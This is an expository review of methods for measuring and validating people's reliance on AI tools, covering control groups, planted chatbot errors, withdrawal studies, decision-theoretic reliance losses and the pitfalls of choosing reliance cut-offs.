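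For open-ended work, the order in which people draft and use the tool can matter. Zhi and colleagues asked 393 people to write an essay about whether a town should accept a company's offer to clean up polluted water. Among those with 30 minutes, one group could use a chatbot only in the first ten minutes and another only in the last ten. In the first group, 94% of essays overlapped with the chatbot's wording, compared with 75% in the second. Nearly a third of the second group said they had used the chatbot for confidence or reassurance. Asking people for a draft before giving them the tool may therefore change what they use it for.

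Comparing a draft written before people had access to an AI with their final version can help show how much they relied on it. Zhi and colleagues did this for the group that got a chatbot late, saving their essays just before it became available. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour, all of which also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They might have thought of some of these in the last ten minutes without the chatbot. To estimate how many, researchers could save essays at the same two points from people who never had a chatbot.

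### A control group without AI

Researchers can use a control group instead of asking people for an initial answer. They randomly assign people to work with or without the AI and compare the groups' averages. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, effort and other characteristics.

However, the comparison applies only to groups. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people give the AI's answer without seeing it, and 80 out of 100 give it after seeing it. The advice raised agreement by 20 points. It may have moved 20 people towards the AI's answer and nobody away, but it could also have moved 40 people towards it and 20 others away. The averages are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one happened.

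Berger and colleagues used both initial answers and control groups in their reanalysis of ten datasets, covering more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. Five of the original studies had recorded each person's judgement with and without advice, so the researchers could observe who changed. The other three had a separate control group, so they had to infer the rate of acceptance for each case:

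acceptance rate = (disagreement without advice − disagreement with advice) / disagreement without advice

If 40% of the control group and 25% of the advised group disagree with the AI about a hotel review, the rate of adopting advice is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40 = 0.375. Averaged over all the datasets, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%.

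Berger and colleagues set the inferred rate for a case to zero whenever the advised group disagreed with the AI more than the control group did, which may distort the rates. Such reversals can happen by chance, and setting them to zero removes the negative errors while keeping the positive ones. The problem is worst when few people judge each case, and in the hotel-review data only five unaided people judged each review.

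Suppose the advice has no effect, everyone has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the AI, and five people in each group judge each case. The true acceptance rate is zero, but the method would give an average of about 0.22. Adding up disagreement over all the cases before dividing would largely prevent this. The method also assigned a rate of zero to cases on which the whole control group agreed with the AI, which pushes the average down even though those cases contain no information about how people handle disagreement.

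Each dataset used only one method, so the reanalysis can't show whether the two methods would give the same result for the same task. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to give an initial answer before seeing the advice, see the advice immediately, or get no advice.

A control group would also be a good test of the offloading score. The one-hour programmers' recordings averaged about 150 steps, and their average score was 0.451, which implies that the same work would have taken about 150 / (1 − 0.451) = 273 steps without AI. If programmers of similar skill built the same applications without AI and needed only 200 steps, the group's score should have been about 0.25. The control group would need as much time as it took to finish, and researchers would have to report how many people gave up, since leaving them out would make the task look easier than it was.

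### Planted wrong answers

If an AI makes an unusual mistake and the same mistake appears in someone's work, the person probably got it from the AI. Researchers can therefore trace reliance by planting unusual errors in the AI's output, without needing the person's initial answer.

Shaw and Nave planted errors in a chatbot's answers in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation.

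| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

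The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people are tempted to give the planted answers even without it. The control group allows a better estimate. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 percentage points over all questions. People opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, accuracy on the questions where they opened it fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points.

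So in 100 cases where people consulted a faulty chatbot, they ended with its answer in about 80, but lost only about 27 correct answers. In most of the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway, with the same answer or a different one. They may have relied on the chatbot in those cases too, for instance by not thinking further, but the experiment can't separate them from people who reached the tempting answer alone.

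Errors that people rarely make on their own would be easier to trace to the chatbot. Suppose the correct answer is 5, most people who get it wrong say 10, and the chatbot gives 7. If 1% of unaided people and 40% of people with the chatbot answer 7, the chatbot accounts for about 39 percentage points. But a strange answer is easier to notice, so people may reject it when they would have accepted a plausible one. A study could include both strange and plausible errors.

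Frequent errors can also change the behaviour under study. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a current chatbot would be on such questions. In their third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and were told after each question whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. Anyone who checks answers will discover the errors and become more cautious, so planting a few errors among many correct answers gives a more realistic result. But with few errors per person, each person's score is very noisy.

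Researchers could validate another measure by checking whether people who score higher on it reproduce more planted errors. For example, in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a three-item trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, they completed the questionnaire after the task, as in the health-advice study by Kopka and colleagues. Planted errors also measure only whether people accept bad output, so someone who hands over most of a job but checks every fact would reproduce few of them.

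### Taking the tool away

Observing how people manage after an AI tool is removed can only approximate how they would have managed if they had never had it. By the time they lose the tool, they may have learned from it, become less practised or skipped reading that they now need.

Zhi and colleagues gave people 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. They scored the essays by counting valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how trustworthy the documents were, and they deducted points for mistakes.

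| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given 30 minutes, those who lost the chatbot after the first 10 minutes scored lower than those who never had it, although they still had 20 minutes to work alone. Pairwise differences between the four 30-minute groups were not significant, but the effect of chatbot access differed between the two time limits (p < 0.001). The people who lost the chatbot also remembered somewhat less of the documents. With 30 minutes instead of 10, they produced only 0.28 more arguments that hadn't appeared in the chatbot's replies, whereas people without a chatbot produced 2.10 more.

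One explanation is that early users relied on the chatbot's summary and never engaged properly with the documents. But when participants had only 10 minutes, early users had the highest average score. They may have relied on the chatbot just as much, but benefited more from the time it saved. Reliance may therefore cause performance to drop after withdrawal, but the drop doesn't measure reliance. Participants also knew when they would lose access, so they could plan for it, which people can't do when a service suddenly fails.

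In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations and increased reported contact with others, but had no significant effect on time spent working.

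Participants may have relied on ChatGPT even if their working hours stayed the same without it. They could have finished less, lowered their standards, used a search engine or asked a colleague. Some described asking other people questions they would normally have asked an AI. To learn about reliance, a withdrawal study has to measure what people produce and what they use instead of the AI.

The most reliant people may also have been missing from the sample, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who needed it for their job might refuse. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group had fully complied, compared with 92% of the one-day group. Failing to stay away from AI might be a sign of dependence, so excluding the people who failed would bias the results.

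At the follow-up two weeks later, people from the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than people from the one-day group. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records cover only one service and fewer people, so they don't prove that the reports were wrong. Still, a reliance score that agreed with one might not agree with the other, so the result of a validity check might depend on which is used as the criterion.

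Withdrawing a tool tests a measure better when researchers score people beforehand. Suppose a firm scores its programmers and then randomly removes the tool from half of them for a week. Among programmers who scored around 0.2, those without the tool finish 5% less work than those who kept it. Among programmers who scored around 0.6, those without it finish 35% less. That pattern would support the score, and random removal would rule out the explanation that high scorers were just slower workers. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison with loneliness as the outcome. The effect of a break from AI was unrelated to people's daily time using it, but was larger for people with older accounts.

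### Combining imperfect criteria

These checks are most useful together if their assumptions fail for different reasons. For example, a deadline might make people use AI more without changing how they treat planted errors, while their skill might affect how they treat those errors but not which deadline they get.

Passing a test is also stronger evidence for a measure if a poor measure would probably have failed. Suppose a good measure has an 80% chance of passing a deadline test and a crude one has a 60% chance. A pass then favours the good measure by only 1.3 to 1. If the chances are 80% and 20% for a withdrawal test, a pass favours the good measure by 4 to 1. Researchers should therefore apply every test to the simplest rival measures too, such as the share of steps involving AI.

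With three measurements of the same people, it is possible to estimate how well one of them reflects what they have in common. If their errors are unrelated:

correlation of A with the common factor = √(correlation of A and B × correlation of A and C / correlation of B and C)

Let A be the offloading score, B the share of planted errors a person reproduces, and C how much less the person gets done without the tool. If A and B correlate at 0.30, A and C at 0.24, and B and C at 0.20, the result is √(0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20) = 0.60. Although the three correlations are low, together they suggest that the score is a moderately good measure of something all three measures share.

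This estimate needs a large sample. With 400 people, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.20 is about 0.10 to 0.29. Across that interval, the estimate would fall from 0.85 to 0.50 if the other two correlations stayed the same. With 40 people, the interval includes zero and the calculation is nearly useless.

The measures may also correlate because of something other than reliance. People with weak programming skills might use AI more, miss more planted errors and show a larger drop in performance when the tool is removed, so all three measures could partly reflect skill. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing everyone's unaided skill at the start and calculating the correlations among people of similar ability.

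When the criteria disagree, researchers can look for the cause in the assumptions behind each one. Suppose a score rises under a deadline, but high scorers lose no more performance than low scorers when the tool is taken away. The score may be counting the wrong steps, or the high scorers may have found a substitute. Recording people's screens while the tool is unavailable would help distinguish these explanations, because the recordings would show whether people copied code from a search engine or wrote it unaided.

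## Deciding when a score means too much reliance

Even a perfectly accurate reliance score couldn't show whether someone relies too much. Suppose a programmer hands over 60% of the work on a web page to an AI. That is sensible if the client only wants a mock-up for a meeting, but reckless if the page takes payments and the programmer has to maintain it for years. Reliance is excessive only relative to some standard, and that standard needs a separate argument because evidence that the score is valid doesn't justify it.

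How much reliance is too much depends on what is at stake. Bo and colleagues note that following bad advice can do extreme damage in medicine and law. In creative work, the concern is that everyone's output becomes alike, and in education, that students don't develop the skill. A student who copies a correct answer has relied too much by the educational standard, even though the answer did no harm.

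### Judging the outcome or the decision

Traditionally, reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world was not wrong to go, even if the result was unlucky. Similarly, suppose a lender gets two identical loan applications, the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and one defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other, although the lender could not have told the two applications apart.

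Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it is more likely to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person who follows the AI has decided well, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for how little the person knew at the time.

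Deciding which information to count when judging reliance is hard, because the same decision may be sensible given one set of information and careless given another. Someone who knows only their own track record and the AI's can do no better than always follow whichever is more accurate. A photographer who overrides automatic exposure in snow also uses a feature of the case, the snow. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false alarms can accept its alarms and check only the cases where it reports no problem.

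Judging reliance by strategy can also excuse people who never check the AI's answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) expect blind reliance to do about as well as evaluating the AI's answers when the AI outperforms people. Counting outcomes still suits safety questions, where luck largely evens out over thousands of cases, but strategy is a fairer basis for judging one person's handful of decisions.

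### Putting the standard into formulas

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave researchers a way to calculate this kind of standard. Their "reliance level" is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. They then compare the person's average payoff, such as the number of correct answers in 100, with that of an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, and picks one of the two answers.

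| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Payoff from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better |
| Rational benchmark | Payoff from making the best choice in each case on the information available |
| Appropriate reliance level | How often the decision-maker who reaches the benchmark follows the AI in disagreements |
| Best payoff at a given level | The most a rational decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly that often |

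People overrely if their reliance level is above the appropriate one and underrely if it is below. The framework also divides the payoff they miss into two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best payoff at the person's level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best payoff at the person's level − actual payoff) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Both are divided by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI judgments could add to the better of the two alone.

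### Does Person A rely too much?

Person A judged 100 hotel reviews with an AI that was right about 80 of them, and disagreed with it 34 times. Suppose the AI also showed whether its confidence was high or low:

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person A right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Low | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Person A would get 70 reviews right alone and the AI would get 80, so the baseline is the higher score, 80. The best strategy is to follow the AI when its confidence is high and ignore it when its confidence is low. When the two disagree, this strategy gets 17 reviews right by following the AI and 9 by ignoring it. Adding the 58 reviews that both had right from the start gives the benchmark, 58 + 17 + 9 = 84 correct answers. The strategy follows the AI in 20 of the 34 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 20/34 = 0.59.

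Person A switched to the AI's answer in 17 of the 34 disagreements, a level of 0.50, and finished with 75 correct answers. By this standard Person A underrelies, although the traditional formula gave 70% overreliance. That formula counts mistakes that nobody could have avoided with the information available. Even someone who followed the best strategy would accept the 8 wrong answers they shared with the AI and 3 wrong answers that came with high confidence, which is 11 of the AI's 20 errors, or 55% overreliance.

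To split the loss, suppose a rational decision-maker could also switch only 17 times. They would make all 17 switches in high-confidence cases, where the AI is right 85% of the time, and get an average of 14.45 correct answers. Keeping Person A's answer would add 0.45 in the other 3 high-confidence cases and 9 in the low-confidence cases. The total is 58 + 14.45 + 0.45 + 9 = 81.9.

reliance loss = (84 − 81.9) / (84 − 80) = 0.53

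discrimination loss = (81.9 − 75) / (84 − 80) = 1.73

The losses add up to more than 1 because Person A did worse than the baseline. Person A would have got 80 answers right by following the AI every time, and about 82 by still switching 17 times but only where the AI was confident. A firm could therefore do more for Person A by teaching them to use the confidence ratings than by telling them to trust the AI.

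The same reliance level can be too high for someone else. Person B also switched in half of their 22 disagreements with the AI, but they are right 90% of the time alone, and the AI was right in only 6 of the 22. Without confidence ratings, Person B should never have switched, so a level of 0.50 is overreliance for Person B.

Guo and colleagues found a similar split when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the benchmark rate, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so an intervention that only lowered their trust would not have fixed the main problem.

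### What the framework assumes

The framework assumes that people form their own answer and look at the AI's before deciding, so it doesn't cover someone who submits the advice unread or someone who never opens it. It also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, which excludes a numerical estimate between them or a letter that mixes the two drafts.

The appropriate level also depends on which information the researcher includes. Without the confidence ratings, Person A should follow the AI in every disagreement, so the appropriate level is 1. The benchmark and baseline are both 80, and because the gap between them is the denominator, the losses are undefined. When the gap is small but not zero, ordinary mistakes produce very large losses.

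Too much information causes the opposite problem. If every review has a different text and the researcher treats the collected data as the whole truth, the rational decision-maker in effect knows each answer in advance. Person A's benchmark would then rise to 92 and the appropriate level to 22/34 = 0.65. Guo and colleagues treat this version of the benchmark as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check the result on held-out data. They use the upper limit for their main results, which means judging by hindsight again, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

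A person can also fall short of the benchmark without being careless. The rational decision-maker knows that the AI is right in 85% of high-confidence disagreements, but Person A may not have been told this. Discrimination loss also doesn't show why someone chose poorly. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, people may misjudge the AI's chance of being right or their own.

Finally, counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a doctor suspects cancer, the AI disagrees, and the AI is right in 85% of such cases. If missing a cancer is six times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, following the AI has an expected harm of 0.15 × 6 = 0.90, and ignoring it has an expected harm of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the doctor should ignore the AI even though it is usually right. The framework can include such weights, but they have to come from outside it.

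### A cut-off based on what people remember

Building a web application involves no single disagreement to score, so for their offloading score, Padmakumar and colleagues instead looked for the level of reliance at which programmers' understanding of their own code became unacceptably poor. They chose this outcome because poorly understood code is expensive to maintain.

After the deadline experiment, the 40 developers each answered ten questions about their application, such as what happened to subtasks when a user deleted the main task. A language model compared each answer with the submitted code and scored it 0 (incorrect), 0.33 (partially correct), 0.67 (mostly correct) or 1 (fully correct). Padmakumar and colleagues used an average of 0.33 as the minimum for adequate understanding.

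Padmakumar and colleagues present this minimum as an illustration and suggest that a real one could come from testing programmers who stay productive over the long term. That testing would be worthwhile, because people with quite different answers can average 0.33. One might give ten partially correct answers, while another gives three fully correct answers, one partially correct and six wrong. The marks may also be too low for some people. The model was given only a few extracts from the code, chosen by matching words, and was instructed to give the lower mark when in doubt. Padmakumar and colleagues compared their other automated labels with human judgements but report no such comparison for recall.

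Across all participants, the offloading score correlated with recall at −0.145, compared with −0.101 for the best of the older measures. The researchers count this as further evidence for the score. With 40 people, however, the 95% confidence interval for −0.145 runs from about −0.44 to 0.17, so the data can't show that the score predicts recall, or that it does so better than the older measures.

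### Removing the people who don't fit

Padmakumar and colleagues then plotted the two scores and noticed a group of 11 or 12 people with moderate to high reliance and high recall. Without this group, the correlation was −0.44. They argued from this stronger correlation that a cut-off on the offloading score could identify overreliance in new sessions without a recall test.

Removing people because they combine high reliance with high recall produces a negative correlation even when there is none. Suppose reliance and recall are unrelated in a group of 40:

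| | Low recall | High recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliance | 10 people | 10 people |
| High reliance | 10 people | 10 people |

The correlation between reliance and recall is 0. Without the 10 people in the bottom right corner, it is −0.50. If the researcher instead removed the 10 people with high reliance and low recall, it would be +0.50, and the same data would seem to show that reliance helps people remember.

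Real scores vary more gradually, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If both scores follow bell curves and correlate at −0.145, leaving out everyone who is above average on both changes the correlation to about −0.41. The exclusion could therefore account for nearly all of the increase that Padmakumar and colleagues found. The two published figures also may not be comparable, because the −0.145 comes from an analysis that recorded only whether recall was at least 0.33, whereas the −0.44 seems to use the full recall score.

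The exclusion also makes the cut-off unusable in practice. A firm would have to give a recall test to any new programmer with a high offloading score to find out whether they belong to the excluded group. The group with high reliance and low recall seems to have had 7 members. If a cut-off flagged all 7 and the 11 people in the excluded group, only 7 of the 18 flagged people (39%) would have poor recall.

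### High reliance while learning

The excluded people may still be the most interesting in the study. They include the five who used AI for features they couldn't build alone. One of these five described planning back and forth with the model to avoid being limited to one line of thinking. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that high reliance is often appropriate when people use the tool to learn. But the other six did not report this reason, and nobody tested what any of them knew beforehand. They may have been experienced programmers who could read the AI's code easily, or people with the longer deadline who had time to study it.

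Interviews with two people from the low-recall group show more directly what went wrong. In some cases they hadn't known that a feature was in their application. In others, they had asked for a "typical" version of something and never checked what they got. By contrast, two people with low reliance scores, whom a study of overreliance alone would miss, said they would have used AI more if they had known what it could do.

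Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, provide better evidence that AI use can affect understanding, because they assigned AI use at random. They had 52 developers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of the developers an AI assistant. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library (p = 0.01) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

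Within the AI group, four people had the assistant write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Shen and Tamkin note that the two approaches look nearly the same. An offloading score might even be higher for the people who asked questions, since each question could add to the estimated saving. Groups of two and four are far too small to support firm conclusions, but Shen and Tamkin defined them by behaviour, not by quiz results.

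A larger experiment had a similar result. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which some of them could ask an AI for help. The number of requests was almost unrelated to how much people improved (coefficient 0.0004, 95% interval −0.122 to 0.124). People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking improved slightly more (coefficient 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). This evidence is only suggestive, because the intervals overlap and people chose how long to work alone.

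If the pattern holds, no cut-off on the amount of reliance will identify poor learning well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes the same difficulty with finished work, since a programmer who uses AI instead of practising and one who uses it to practise better can produce identical output but acquire different levels of skill. A firm that cares about learning should therefore also record whether people attempt the problem first and question the answers they get.

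### Testing a cut-off on new people

A cut-off usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data, so researchers should test it on people whose data weren't used to choose it. They should decide on the cut-off, the outcome and any exceptions before that test. An exception for learners is legitimate if it depends on something recorded before the recall test, such as whether people said at the start that they could build the feature alone.

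Suppose a cut-off is tried on 200 new programmers and flags 35 of the 50 who have poor recall and 45 of the other 150. It catches 70% of the people with poor recall, but only 35 of the 80 people flagged (44%) have it. In a firm where just 20 of 200 programmers have poor recall, a cut-off with the same error rates would flag 14 of them and 54 others, so only about one in five of those flagged would have poor recall. That may be good enough for offering a short refresher on the code, but not for calling a disciplinary meeting.

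Researchers who can't recruit a second sample can divide the first. Wu and colleagues fitted their model to four fifths of the participants, predicted the later performance of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for everyone. The average squared error in predicting puzzle accuracy was 0.893 when the model assumed that everyone would improve equally. It fell to 0.831 when the model used starting ability and the number of AI requests, and to 0.809 with starting ability and time spent working alone. Since the number of requests had almost no relationship with improvement, most of the reduction in error must have come from starting ability. A reliance cut-off should likewise have to predict better than a simple test of skill.

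Splitting a sample works only if the researchers repeat every choice, including whom to exclude, without looking at the people on whom they will test their predictions. Even then, the result applies only to similar people doing similar tasks with similar tools.

A cut-off that passes would only predict who understands their code poorly. That wouldn't show that relying less would help them, because weak programmers may both use more AI and remember less. To find out, a firm could take programmers above the cut-off, ask a random half to write the first version of each feature themselves, and compare the two halves' recall a month later.
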